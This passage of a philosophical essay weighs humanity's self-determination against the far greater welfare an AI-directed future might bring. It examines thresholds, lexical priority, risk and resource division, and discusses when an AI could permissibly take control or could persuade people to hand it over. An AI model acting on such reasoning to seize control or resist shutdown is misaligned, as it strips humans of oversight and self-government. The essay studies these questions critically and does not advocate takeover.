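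Neither Heikkinen nor Mogensen thinks the strongest individual claim should always prevail. Mogensen thinks nobody should accept that saving one identified person takes priority over vaccinating a population, however many lives the vaccine would save. Heikkinen agrees, and follows Frick in treating the strongest individual claim as only one part of what makes an act right. To keep the examples plausible, Heikkinen therefore has to assume that the long-term option isn't overwhelmingly better, though it may well be when 10³⁰ beings are at stake.

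Greaves and MacAskill object that limits on aggregation would rule out some clear duties. When a Briton decides whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen decides whether to vote, the expected benefit to any other particular person is tiny, yet sometimes they clearly ought to do it. Heikkinen replies that partially aggregative views do count small benefits, but don't let them outweigh something much more serious. Someone can have a duty to vote and still be right to skip voting to save a life. Greaves and MacAskill concede something similar in a footnote, where they credit a referee with the point that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Heikkinen's reply is the stronger argument. But Heikkinen admits that partial aggregation has problems in cases of risk and repeated choice, and ultimately advises longtermists to argue against limits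 on aggregation instead of trying to accommodate them.

### Does anyone have to create happier people?

Mogensen puts more weight on what philosophers call the non-identity problem than on the issue of small benefits, because the long-term future could involve large ones. Most decisions with large effects on the far future also change who will be born. Almost everyone in an AI-directed future would never have been born in a self-directed one, so they could not say that they would have been worse off under human rule.

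Mogensen gives the example of Hiroko, who wants to conceive a child. Because of an infection, any child she conceives now will be born blind, while a different child conceived a year later would be born sighted. Mogensen assumes, as he says most people do, that blindness lowers a person's welfare. He accepts that it would be better to wait but doubts that Hiroko has to. She may have the blind child if her only alternative is to have no child, and she may have no child if her only alternative is to have the sighted one. He challenges anyone who thinks it would be wrong to have the blind child instead of the sighted one to explain why.

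Mogensen argues that Hiroko's freedom to choose does not depend on the stakes being small. If she faced the same choice over and over, she could permissibly make it the same way every time, however large the total loss in welfare became. He thinks improving the long-term future is even less like a duty, because it mostly replaces people who would have lived well with people who would live even better. The intuition that parents should wait is strongest when the alternative is a child with a disability, and few people think parents must wait for a child with unusually good senses.

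To explain this, Mogensen uses Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's justifying strength, which can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and its requiring strength, which can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. For example, a person may break a lunch date to save a life at great risk to herself, but she may also stay at home and play video games. The chance to save a life therefore has great justifying strength but not much requiring strength. Mogensen suggests that the value of creating happy people gives a reason with no requiring strength. The misery of people who would have bad lives does have requiring strength. This difference explains why couples don't have to conceive a happy child but shouldn't conceive one whose life would be full of suffering.

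On this view, the objection to self-determination doesn't establish an obligation to create a better future. Even if a future of 10³⁰ happier beings would be vastly better, humanity could decline to create it, and voters who rejected it in a referendum would do nothing wrong.

However, the view doesn't clearly protect people from a coup. On Mogensen's account, creating happy lives has justifying strength in proportion to how good the lives are. If that strength can justify violating a constraint, then creating 10³⁰ happy lives could make it permissible for a company to seize control, even though it would have no duty to. In Mogensen's examples, happy lives justify burdens on the parents, their other children and the environment, which leaves open whether they could also justify violating someone's rights. Anyone who relies on his view to rule out a coup has to claim that happy lives can't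 justify such violations.

Defenders of stakes-sensitivity also reply that a good person asks more than what she must do to avoid acting wrongly. Suppose she could press either of two buttons, and one of them would make a thousand future lives much happier without making anyone worse off. Even if she has no duty to press it, she would be making a mistake if she pressed the other for no reason. It is hard to deny that high stakes matter to what she ought to do in this broader sense. Voters also care about "ought" in this sense, because they want to know how best to use their vote as well as which votes would be wrong. But the argument doesn't help a company that wants to justify a coup, because the revised principle leaves serious constraints in place.

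Greaves and MacAskill reply to the non-identity argument that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, even though most of the damage will fall on people who haven't been born and climate policy will affect who they are. This is a strong reply. Mogensen could point to future lives that climate change would make miserable, but most people think governments should also prevent a future in which everyone has a decent life that is much worse than it could have been. If they are right, reasons to improve future people's lives have some requiring strength even when the people would be different.

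### Where would the threshold be?

Many people who believe in constraints don't think they are absolute. Threshold deontology is the view that one may override a constraint once enough good is at stake. For example, a threshold deontologist might say that one may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. Nozick himself left this possibility open, writing in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether one could violate constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

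The legal philosopher Larry Alexander attacked such views in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). He thinks the location of any threshold is arbitrary, since nothing explains why it should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Thresholds also seem to have strange results when the number of people in danger is just below the threshold. If torturing someone is permissible only if at least a thousand people would be saved, and 999 are in danger, it seems one could make the torture permissible by endangering one more person, who would then be saved with the rest.

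A threshold deontologist can reply that the threshold is vague, like the line between a hill and a mountain. That seems a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't help with cosmic numbers, which are far from the line. Suppose one may override the constraint against taking control when the gain exceeds T good lives. The AI-directed future meets the threshold when gNw > T. For any finite T and any fixed welfare gap above zero, a large enough population satisfies this condition. If lives are 1 per cent better under AI direction and 10³⁰ beings will live, the gain is 10²⁸ good lives. The constraint would then hold only if T were more than a billion billion times the number of people now alive.

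A person could set T that high, but then nothing that could happen on Earth would meet the threshold. She would have to let everyone now living die rather than take control from them for a while. A fixed threshold is therefore either low enough for the cosmic argument to meet it or so high that the constraint is absolute in ordinary cases. The formula is also the same as the one for procedural value, with T in place of P, so if a fixed threshold is all that protects self-determination, treating it as a constraint only makes the number larger.

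### Making the constraint absolute

The simplest solution is to have no threshold, so that no benefit is large enough to override the constraint. This would forbid an emergency government from taking control without asking, even if that were the only way to stop a plague from killing everybody. Most people would accept such a government. Extinction would also end humanity's self-determination forever, so caring about self-determination is itself a reason to want an exception.

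She could allow an exception for temporary control that preserves the possibility of self-government, and otherwise keep the constraint absolute. This deals with the plague, but it makes the constraint depend on whether rulers will give power back. People would have to judge that in advance, and usurpers have often promised to give power back. Absolute constraints also have trouble with small probabilities, since nearly anything a developer does carries some tiny risk of ending human control.

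### A threshold that rises with the number of people wronged

A fixed threshold is the same whether an act takes control from ten people or ten billion. It seems more reasonable to require a greater benefit when an act wrongs more people. Suppose each person wronged adds t good lives to the threshold, so the threshold is tM when an act wrongs M people. If t is 1,000, taking control from two people requires a gain of more than 2,000 good lives.

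The result depends on who counts as wronged. If only the ten billion people alive when the AI takes over are wronged, the threshold is 10¹³ good lives and no longer grows with N. If everyone who ever lives under AI direction is wronged, M equals N and the condition becomes gNw > tN. N cancels, as it did when self-determination was a constant good for each person, so the AI has to improve lives by a fraction greater than t/w.

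| Threshold | Size with 10³⁰ beings | Welfare gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at ten billion good lives | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1,000 good lives for each person alive at the takeover | 10¹³ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1,000 good lives for each being under AI direction | 10³³ | 1,000 |
| Absolute constraint | No limit | None is enough |

If every being counts toward the threshold, the AI would have to make the average life more than a thousand times better to override self-determination. This protects self-determination even if AI direction would create far more beings, because each extra happy being adds about one good life to the gain but a thousand to the threshold. Adding a constant good for each person did not provide this protection.

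That advantage is also a reason for doubt. It is hard to believe that creating a happy being who has no vote raises the benefit needed to justify a takeover by a thousand good lives. The figure of 1,000 is also high. People who accept thresholds often use numbers like that for killing or torturing someone, and losing a share in self-government is much less bad than death. If t were 0.05 instead, the AI would have to improve lives by only 5 per cent.

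Most later people would never have existed without the takeover, which also raises the question of whether it wrongs them at all. I think this non-identity problem is less serious here than it was for welfare, because a person can have a complaint about her treatment without being worse off overall. Someone born into slavery has a complaint against her owners even if her parents met only because they were enslaved. Similarly, people born under an AI that refuses to let them govern themselves might have a complaint against it, though they could hardly have one against a vote held before they were born if they remain free to reverse it.

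### A threshold that only averted harm can meet

Thresholds seem most plausible when violating a constraint would prevent a disaster. Many people would kill one person to save a million from death, but hardly anyone would do so to bring a million extra happy people into existence. This suggests that only averted harm should count towards the threshold, so creating happy beings would not help to meet it, however many there were.

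This version fits well with Mogensen's view that happy lives and miserable ones give different kinds of reasons, if we add that the value of happy lives can't justify violating a constraint. This version removes most of the cosmic argument, because filling the galaxies with happy digital minds averts no harm. Raising average welfare by 10 per cent mostly doesn't either, because the happier people would be different people, and those they replace would have had good lives.

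The constraint is harder to defend when the AI would prevent misery. Suppose that under human rule, one being in a billion would have a life of terrible suffering, and that an AI would prevent this by taking control. With 10³⁰ beings, it would prevent 10²¹ miserable lives. If the threshold for overriding the constraint is 10¹³ such lives, the AI would reach it by preventing just one for every 10¹⁷ beings. Limits on aggregation don't protect the constraint here, because each victim has as strong a claim as anyone could have. Heikkinen similarly suggests that longtermists who want to accommodate these limits might have to concentrate on preventing the very worst futures.

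The example isn't far-fetched if Bentham's Bulldog is right that humans would tend to neglect digital minds. Some supporters of self-determination may accept the result. A right to govern oneself has never included a right to torture others, and many people think foreign powers may intervene to stop a genocide. But an intervention should go no further than it has to. If an AI could protect digital minds by shutting down the computers on which people abuse them, it wouldn't be justified in taking control of everything else. A complete takeover would be permissible only if nothing less would protect them.

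This threshold could also rise with the number of beings under AI direction. If the AI had to prevent five miserable lives for every hundred beings, it could not take over to prevent misery in 4 per cent of lives. That would leave 4 × 10²⁸ miserable lives unprevented, and it is very hard to believe that protecting humanity's control over its future is worth that much misery. Counting only averted harm therefore answers people who want to take control to create more happiness, but it gives much less protection against an AI that would prevent misery on a large scale. If AI systems would cause more misery than humans, the same reasoning supports strong measures to keep humans in charge.

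### AI systems that obey absolute constraints

Absolute constraints may be worth building into an AI even if morality contains none. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems to refuse certain acts however much value they expect those acts to produce. One of his examples closely resembles the cosmic argument. Suppose the resources needed to make a hundred humans happy could instead make a million "super-beneficiaries" ten times happier. An AI that simply maximised wellbeing might then replace humanity.

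Developers could try to prevent this by teaching the AI that humans are more valuable than any number of super-beneficiaries. Barrington thinks teaching this claim is risky if it isn't true. A capable system might discover the mistake, and if it didn't, it would draw further conclusions from it. For instance, it might decide that human DNA makes people valuable, and then replace them with many creatures that have human DNA but feel nothing. An AI with an absolute duty needs no false belief, because it can accept that the super-beneficiaries would be better and still refuse to replace anyone.

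Barrington objects on both moral and procedural grounds to letting a few engineers build something that would destroy people's lives and communities. His procedural argument is that societies don't let elected officials do whatever they think will maximise expected value. He finds it plausible that similar limits should apply to people who create technology that will affect all of humanity. The argument is modest but good. Even competent, well-meaning officials work within limits, partly because the public never authorised them to go beyond those limits. AI developers have even less authority, since nobody elected them.

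He also argues that an AI that wants to kill millions of innocent people is much more likely to be misaligned, meaning that it doesn't behave as its developers want, than to have correctly worked out that the killing is for the best. The same reasoning applies to taking control. Suppose that before testing a system, its developers think there is a one in 100 chance that it is misaligned in a way that would make it seek power, and a one in 100,000 chance that a takeover would be right. If they then find that it wants to take over, the odds are about a thousand to one that it is misaligned. The size of the future doesn't change this, because a bad AI in charge of 10³⁰ beings could do about as much harm as a good one could do good.

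Barrington suggests one way to train such a system is to combine a part that looks for the most valuable plan with a separate part that vetoes plans with too great a risk of violating a duty. So that the system can still act, he multiplies the seriousness of a possible violation by its probability and treats the result as zero if it is small enough. He thinks absolute duties would also make an AI easier to correct, because an AI that preferred not to be shut down could still have a duty not to interfere with the off switch.

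Barrington recognises that the main difficulty is specifying the duties. An AI forbidden to kill people might make them so miserable that they kill themselves. A duty not to take control would be harder to specify than a duty not to kill, because there are many legitimate ways to gain influence. An AI could follow the duty to the letter and still persuade people to vote to hand over control, or give such good advice that they stopped making decisions without it. Forbidding it to persuade or advise anyone would make it nearly useless, so its developers would have to decide how much influence is too much.

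## Can self-determination take priority over any amount of welfare?

Someone who treats self-determination as a constraint can agree that the AI-directed future is better and still hold that no one may seize control to bring it about. A bolder defender can deny that it is better by claiming that self-determination has lexical priority, which means that any difference in self-determination decides which future is better, and welfare only breaks ties. On this view, the welfare of even the largest population could not outweigh a loss of self-determination.

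### Futures as pairs of numbers

Let a future be a pair (d, W), where d is the degree of self-determination, from 0 for none to 1 for full control, and W is total welfare. The future with the higher d is better, and W matters only when d is equal, so no increase in W makes up for a lower d. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith compares this to alphabetical order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. A self-directed future with 10³⁰ good lives is (1, 10³⁰). A future in which an AI has control and makes everyone a million times happier is (0, 10³⁶), which ranks lower.

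Making P infinite in the original formula would not do the same job. Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs could cure the patient, but the first has a 20 per cent chance of killing him, the second a 1 per cent chance, and the third one chance in 100 million. If a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. With pairs, the first numbers are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the third drug is best. Likewise, if P were infinite, a policy with a 1 per cent chance of keeping humanity in control would be as good as one with a 99 per cent chance.

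Lexical priority also has different implications from a constraint, because it makes self-determination something to promote. If a company could save humanity from losing control forever only by seizing power for thirty years, the seizure would lead to the better future on this view. The gradual drift into dependence on AI, which the constraint didn't rule out, would be a disaster, and so would a unanimous vote for an irrevocable handoff, however much happier the voters and their descendants became.

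### Rawls's priority of liberty

The term "lexical priority" comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls's first principle of justice gives each person an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that everyone can have together, including freedom of conscience, freedom of speech, and the right to vote and hold office. His second principle governs social and economic inequalities. The first principle has lexical priority over the second, so a society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, never just to make people richer.

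Rawls thinks liberty takes priority only once a society is well enough off for its members to exercise their liberties effectively. A poorer society may limit some liberties if it must do so to reach that point. His original argument was that as people become better off, further wealth matters less to them and liberty matters more, until it would be irrational to give up liberty for more wealth.

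The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised the priority Rawls gave to liberty in a 1973 essay, *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority*. He pointed out that laws against libel and pollution restrict liberty to prevent harms that aren't losses of liberty, and that when liberties conflict, people have to judge which are worth more, not just which arrangement contains more liberty. Hart also doubted that every rational person would refuse to give up some political liberty for a great increase in prosperity, especially if the sacrifice was temporary. He suspected that Rawls was relying on his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who counts political activity among the chief goods of life. Rawls accepted much of this criticism. He later denied that liberty as such has priority, and based the priority of particular liberties on two capacities of citizens, a sense of justice and the ability to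 form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life good.

These reasons don't carry over well to a species. A comfortable person may well have little use for more wealth, which gives her a reason to turn down a small improvement in her own life, but not to withhold a decent life from somebody else. Most of the welfare at stake in a handoff belongs to other people. Rawls's two capacities also belong to individuals, who under a benevolent AI could still worship, argue, and change their minds about how to live. They would lose their share in government, which Rawls counts as a basic liberty, but he doesn't treat it as absolute. He allows that Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes might be just if Mill's assumptions were true.

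Hart's public-spirited citizen is a better model for people who think humanity's control of its future takes priority over any amount of welfare. But that citizen represents an ideal of the good life that people who prefer private pursuits to governing don't share.

Rawls's condition is more useful here than his argument. A defender could say that self-determination has priority only when the self-directed future gives nearly everybody a decent life. She could then accept AI rule to end mass poverty, as in Lovett's example of the benevolent dictator, but reject it if it would only make comfortable people more comfortable. This removes some of the worst implications of lexical priority, but when the self-directed future does give nearly everybody a decent life, the smallest gain in self-determination still outweighs any gain in welfare.

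### Does a little self-determination outrank everything?

On the lexical view, any gain in self-determination outweighs any amount of welfare. If humans took back the choice of public holidays from an AI, their self-determination would rise slightly, and on this view that would be worth more than excellent lives for 10³⁰ beings. Hardly anybody believes this, so defenders of self-determination need a weaker claim.

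*Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) distinguishes two ways in which one good can outrank another. With strong superiority, any amount of the first good, however small, is better than any amount of the second. With weak superiority, some amount of the first is better than any amount of the second, but that amount may have to be large. James Griffin, who first drew the distinction, called these "trumping" and "discontinuity". W. D. Ross claimed strong superiority for virtue when he said that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of it. Derek Parfit's best-known example is of weak superiority. He compares a century of ecstasy with an eternity in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes, and thinks the century would be the better life, although each day of the eternity would be worth living.

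Weak superiority suits self-determination much better. On this view, humanity can hand over decisions about public holidays and interest rates for modest benefits, but full control over its main decisions for as long as humanity lasts is better than any amount of welfare without that control.

### A thousand small steps

Suppose ten billion people lead good lives each century, and a thousand decisions do most to settle humanity's course. In a type-0 century, humans make all of these decisions. In a type-1 century, an AI makes the least important one. In a type-2 century, it makes the two least important, and so on up to type 1,000, in which humans make none of them. Lives are equally good in every type of century, so total welfare depends only on how many centuries there are.

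A believer in weak superiority thinks that some number of type-0 centuries, say ten, is better than any number of type-1,000 centuries. If adding enough centuries could always make up for losing one more decision, then eleven type-1 centuries might be at least as good as the ten of type 0, and twelve type-2 centuries at least as good as those eleven. After a thousand steps, some number of type-1,000 centuries would be at least as good as the original ten, which contradicts weak superiority. So at some step, enough centuries of one type must be better than any number of the next type, even though the two types differ by a single decision.

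In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove this for any finite sequence, on two assumptions. The first is that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The second is that for any two things, either one is better than the other or they are equally good.

The theorem leaves a defender some room, because it commits her only to a weak superiority. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three objects worth 5, 3 and 2, in which each further copy of an object adds half as much value as the copy before. Any number of copies of the third object is worth less than 4, so a single copy of the first is better. But no object is strongly superior to the next, since three copies of the second are worth 5.25 and three copies of the third are worth 3.5. Each is only weakly superior to the next. For example, two copies of the first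 are worth 7.5, while any number of copies of the second is worth less than 6.

This also shows that one thing can be superior to another without being infinitely better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say that people can take the theorem as an argument against superiority or as evidence that superiority is a less radical difference than it sounds. The second reading makes the break easier to accept. But if self-determination outranks welfare only because the value of centuries without it levels off, the defender has gone back to a ceiling on welfare and its difficulties. Griffin wanted to avoid this, and said that the lesser goods in his examples keep their full value as they accumulate but still never amount to the greater one.

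She could also deny that all the steps are small. One of the thousand decisions may be whether to keep the AI in charge, and Estlund's distinction between authorising a ruler and alienating one's sovereignty suggests that losing this power is far worse than losing control of interest rates, so a break there would not be surprising. But this step can also be divided. Suppose that ten billion voters can dismiss the AI by a bare majority, and that the required majority then rises by one vote at a time until dismissal has to be unanimous. That takes about five billion steps, and at one of them, raising the requirement by a single vote must produce a weak superiority. She can say that the break has no precise location, but it is still hard to believe that there is one.

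### One chance in a trillion

Giving self-determination priority over any amount of welfare causes worse problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose humanity has to choose between two policies, each of which gives it roughly an even chance of keeping control. Under the first, 10³⁰ beings lead poor lives, each worth a tenth of a good life. Under the second, the same number lead excellent lives, each worth two good lives. The first policy's chance of preserving self-determination is higher by 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion).

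The natural way to extend a lexical ordering to risky choices is to take the expected value of each number in the pair separately, then compare the results in the usual order. The expected values are (0.5 + 10⁻¹², 10²⁹) for the first policy and (0.5, 2 × 10³⁰) for the second. The first policy ranks higher because its first number is higher, even though it produces 1.9 × 10³⁰ fewer good lives in expectation. Lexical priority therefore lets an imperceptible gain in the chance of self-determination outweigh all the welfare in the universe. This is the reverse of the original objection, in which an imperceptible gain in welfare was enough to outweigh self-determination.

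The example is artificial, but the problem would arise in practice too, because almost any policy slightly affects humanity's chance of keeping control. A new hospital, for instance, slightly changes who will be alive to vote, invent things and run for office. Two policies would almost never give humanity exactly the same chance of keeping control, so welfare would almost never affect the choice between them.

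Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a similar objection to absolute prohibitions. In their example, a skier poses a mortal threat to several people, and nobody can be sure whether he is doing it intentionally. Someone who thinks it absolutely wrong to kill an unintentional threat needs to know how sure she must be that the threat is intentional before she may shoot. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the objection to any theory with lexical priorities, including those that rank outcomes. If artistic masterpieces are lexically better than modest improvements in poor people's lives, then all charitable money should go to art schools, since almost anybody has a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece.

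Huemer sees three ways to respond. The first is to count any probability, however small, which leads to the result in the art schools example. The second is to count only certainties, but then the priority never applies, because nothing is ever certain. Under this rule, a company 99.99 per cent sure that its AI would permanently end human control could still release it for a large enough gain in welfare. The third is to set a minimum probability and ignore anything below it.

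### Ignoring small risks

People already ignore some very small risks. Martin Smith gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Driving there has a tiny chance of killing somebody, but few people think this makes the trip wrong, even if they think that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Smith explores a rule that lets people ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold and then compare the remaining outcomes in lexical order.

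The rule doesn't help with the two policies because under both, humanity has about a 50 per cent chance of losing control, which is too large to ignore. Only the difference between the policies is tiny. A defender might therefore ignore differences in probability smaller than, say, one in a billion, and choose by welfare in those cases. She would then choose the excellent lives.

But small differences can add up. If we start with a policy that has a 50 per cent chance of preserving self-determination, we can repeatedly replace it with one whose chance is lower by half a billionth and which produces a little more welfare. Each replacement counts as an improvement, because the loss is too small to matter. After a billion replacements, the chance is zero. Yet the last policy is far worse than the first when the two are compared directly, since a difference of 50 percentage points is well above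 the threshold. Anyone who accepts the threshold must therefore accept either that "better than" can be circular or that a series of improvements can lead to the certain loss of self-determination.

The same thing can happen through separate decisions. According to Huemer's principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", if one may do A whether or not one does B, and may do B whether or not one does A, then one may do both. Ignoring small risks conflicts with this principle, since two risks just below the threshold can add up to one above it. Self-determination would face far more than two risks. Suppose that people ignore any risk below one in a billion, and that each new use of AI has a one in ten billion chance of permanently ending humanity's control over its future. People would ignore the risk from each use, but after ten billion uses, the chance that humanity has lost control is about 63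 per cent.

One could limit the total risk instead. Huemer rejects this for criminal trials. If it were absolutely wrong to exceed a certain total risk of punishing the innocent, each conviction would use up some of that allowance, and juries would have to demand ever stronger proof as more people were convicted. A shared limit is more sensible for self-determination, because all the risks threaten the same thing and governments could divide the allowance as they divide limits on emissions. However, over millions of years people would exhaust any modest allowance. The original problem would then return, because no gain in welfare could justify even the slightest additional risk.

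Smith has a different worry, that the size of a risk depends on how one describes it. Suppose that ten of ten million identical pills are poisoned, the rest are painkillers, and risks below two in ten million may be ignored. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is one in ten million, so someone who treats the ten pills as ten separate outcomes may ignore them all. Humanity could likewise lose control in thousands of different ways, each too improbable to count.

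To avoid this, Smith suggests ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal, in his sense, if it would need a special explanation. A fatal accident on a short trip would need one if the driver was sober and the car was sound. But if someone picks a pill at random and gets one of the ten poisoned ones, nothing needs explaining, whichever pill it was. Dividing an outcome into smaller parts therefore doesn't make it ignorable. Applied to a handoff, the proposal gives sensible results at first. If a new hospital led to humanity losing its freedom, that would need a special explanation, so one may ignore the possibility. One may not ignore the possibility of people losing control to systems far more capable than they are, because that would need no special explanation, however many ways it could happen.

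On Smith's account, "X or Y" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so risks don't add up even when they should. Suppose humanity made ten billion decisions, each of which could end its control only through some freak accident. Losing control through at least one of these accidents would still count as abnormal, so people could ignore that possibility even if it was nearly certain to happen. Smith presents his proposal as a way to model lexical priority and doesn't argue that anything actually has it.

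### Absolutism with ordinary numbers

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. Smith explains how this works for lives and headaches. If the first headache has a badness of 1, the second adds ½, the third adds ¼, and so on, then the total badness of any number of headaches stays below 2. A death with a badness of 2 is therefore worse than any number of headaches. But its badness is finite, so a one in 100 million chance of causing it counts for almost nothing, and the trip to the pharmacy is permissible.

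The equivalent for self-determination is to give welfare a ceiling B and set P equal to B. No amount of welfare can then make up for the certain loss of self-determination, but an extra 10⁻¹² chance of keeping it is worth only 10⁻¹² × B. Under the earlier formula, V = B(1 − exp(−Nw/K)), the ranking of the two policies depends on K, which sets how quickly value approaches the ceiling. If K is 10³⁰, the poor lives are worth about 0.10B and the excellent ones about 0.86B, so the policy with the excellent lives ranks higher. If K is 10¹², both populations are so close to the ceiling that the difference between them is much smaller than 10⁻¹² × B, and the policy with the poor lives ranks higher.

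So the method gives the right answer only if the ceiling is very high. If each of the first lives is worth about one unit, as before, B must also be about 10³⁰, and so must P. Humanity's self-determination would have to be worth 10³⁰ good lives, or 10²⁰ for each person now alive. The defender would have to accept that valuation in small cases too. If an AI made everyone on a planet of ten billion people a thousand times happier, the gain would still be worth less than their self-determination by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

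Huemer recommends giving up lexical priority and giving every reason a finite weight. If losing self-determination for sure has weight P, then a probability p of losing it has weight pP, and the paradoxes about risk disappear. He thinks rights and justice can still be extremely important on this view. But if P is finite and welfare has no ceiling, the welfare of 10³⁰ beings again outweighs self-determination. A defender who wants self-determination to prevail over any number of lives, but also wants to ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing it, needs to represent its value with something more complicated than a single number or an ordered pair.

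### What if the two futures are on a par?

She might retreat to the weaker claim that no one can weigh self-determination precisely against welfare. The objection relies on the assumption that both belong on one scale, which many people find its least believable part.

Chang's *Introduction* to a collection on incommensurable values distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit can measure them both. They are incomparable if no positive comparison between them is true, meaning that neither is better, they aren't equal, and no other such relation holds. Incommensurable things can still be comparable, since one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. So even if no common unit can measure both self-determination and happy lives, an AI-directed future could still be better than one humanity decides for itself.

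Chang doubts that two things are ever incomparable just because they have different kinds of value. One example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, which some people think is too different to compare. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter whose creativity is of the same kind as Michelangelo's. A series of painters, each slightly better than the last, could lead from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang thinks no slight improvement could make a painter who is comparable with Mozart incomparable with him, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. A similar argument could apply to self-determination and welfare. An AI-directed future full of excellent lives is plainly better than a self-directed one in which humans choose only the public holidays. If humans in the second future regain one decision at a time, the two futures should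 remain comparable all the way to full self-determination. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, goes further and argues that no bearers of value are incomparable.

Ruth Chang argues that besides being better, worse or equal, one option can stand in a fourth relation to another, which she calls being "on a par". Some people, for example, can't say whether a career in law would be better or worse for them than one in philosophy. If the two careers were exactly equal, a small pay rise for lawyers would make law the better choice, and often it doesn't. An AI-directed future might likewise be on a par with a self-directed one, and remain so if it contained a few more happy people.

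Parity would replace the break-even gap with a range. Suppose that self-determination is on a par with any welfare gain between 10⁹ and 10¹³ good lives. With 10³⁰ beings, the AI-directed future is worse if the welfare gap is below 10⁻²¹, on a par if it is between 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻¹⁷, and better if it is above that. A gap of 1 per cent is 10¹⁵ times the top of that range. A limited range therefore makes no practical difference, because in a large enough universe the welfare gain will exceed the top of the range, just as it would exceed a precise value.

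For parity to hold however much welfare grows, the range would need to have no upper limit, so that full self-determination was on a par with every gain in welfare above a certain size. The definition of parity allows this. An unlimited range would even help with the sequence argument, which assumes that of any two things, either one is better or they are equal. But the familiar examples of parity are close calls, and large enough changes settle them. A small rise in lawyers' pay may not decide between the two careers, but for most people a hundredfold rise would.

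Joseph Raz holds that being a friend partly consists in refusing to compare friendship with money. Chang replies that someone who finds it insulting to weigh a friendship against a dollar presumably thinks the friendship is worth more, which is itself a comparison. People who say that humanity's freedom can't be compared with other goods may likewise mean that it is worth more than anything an AI could offer. If so, they are claiming that freedom is superior, and the arguments about small steps and small risks apply to that claim.

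Even an unlimited range would give supporters of human control less than they want, because if the futures are on a par, humanity could either keep control or give it up without making a mistake. The range would also have to cover risky choices. If an additional one-in-a-trillion chance of self-determination were on a par with any amount of welfare, people could permissibly choose poor lives for 10³⁰ beings to get that chance, which is only slightly more plausible than the claim that they must.

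## Can dividing the universe's resources avoid the conflict?

The universe is big enough to divide between humans and AI systems, so neither has to make the main decisions everywhere. Humans could govern the Earth, the solar system or some larger region nearby, and AI systems could use everything farther away to produce as much value as they can.

The objection assumes that the value of self-determination has a ceiling and that outcome value grows with resources, which suggests dividing the resources. If people can reach the ceiling on one planet, they don't need other galaxies, and an AI with billions of galaxies would lose very little by leaving them that planet. Bentham's Bulldog proposes such a division as a compromise. Humans would have complete control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest. He adds that distant resources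 take a very long time to reach, so people who care little about the distant future would give up little that they want.

### What a small share costs

The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars. Suppose humans keep one star system, AI systems direct the others, and value is proportional to the number of stars. Even if humans did nothing worthwhile with their star, the galaxy would still produce 99.999999999 per cent of the value it could have produced if AI systems directed every star.

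But a tiny fraction of an astronomical number can still be large. Let s be the share of resources that humans keep, and suppose that their region is as densely populated as the rest. Compared with a complete handoff, the division preserves P but forgoes the welfare gap g for a share s of all N beings. It is therefore better than a complete handoff only when sgNw is less than P, or

s < P/(gNw).

With the usual figures (P = 10¹⁰, N = 10³⁰, w = 1) and a welfare gap of 0.1, humanity's share s must be below 10⁻¹⁹. If each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach has as many stars as the Milky Way, there are 2 × 10²¹ stars, and humanity could keep about 200 of them. If N is instead the 10⁵⁸ lives given in *Superintelligence*, the largest permissible share falls to 10⁻⁴⁷, or about 40 tonnes of the matter in those stars.

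A person who simply adds up value might still refuse to leave humanity its own planet. The division appeals to people who care about proportions, or who have to reach an agreement with someone who wants something else. It is also much better than human control of everything if governing one star system gives humanity all of P, because governing the other galaxies would then add nothing to P and forgo nearly all the extra welfare.

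### Sharing with digital minds

The best-known figures for such a compromise come from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). The paper discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings that are far more efficient than humans at turning resources into wellbeing. Digital minds could be super-beneficiaries because they might think thousands of times faster than people, feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce, or need far fewer resources to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, there would be a strong case for giving it to the digital minds when energy is scarce.

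Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | How good it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Best from an ordinary human perspective |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best for a total utilitarian |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian, and perhaps over 90% as desirable as A for humans |

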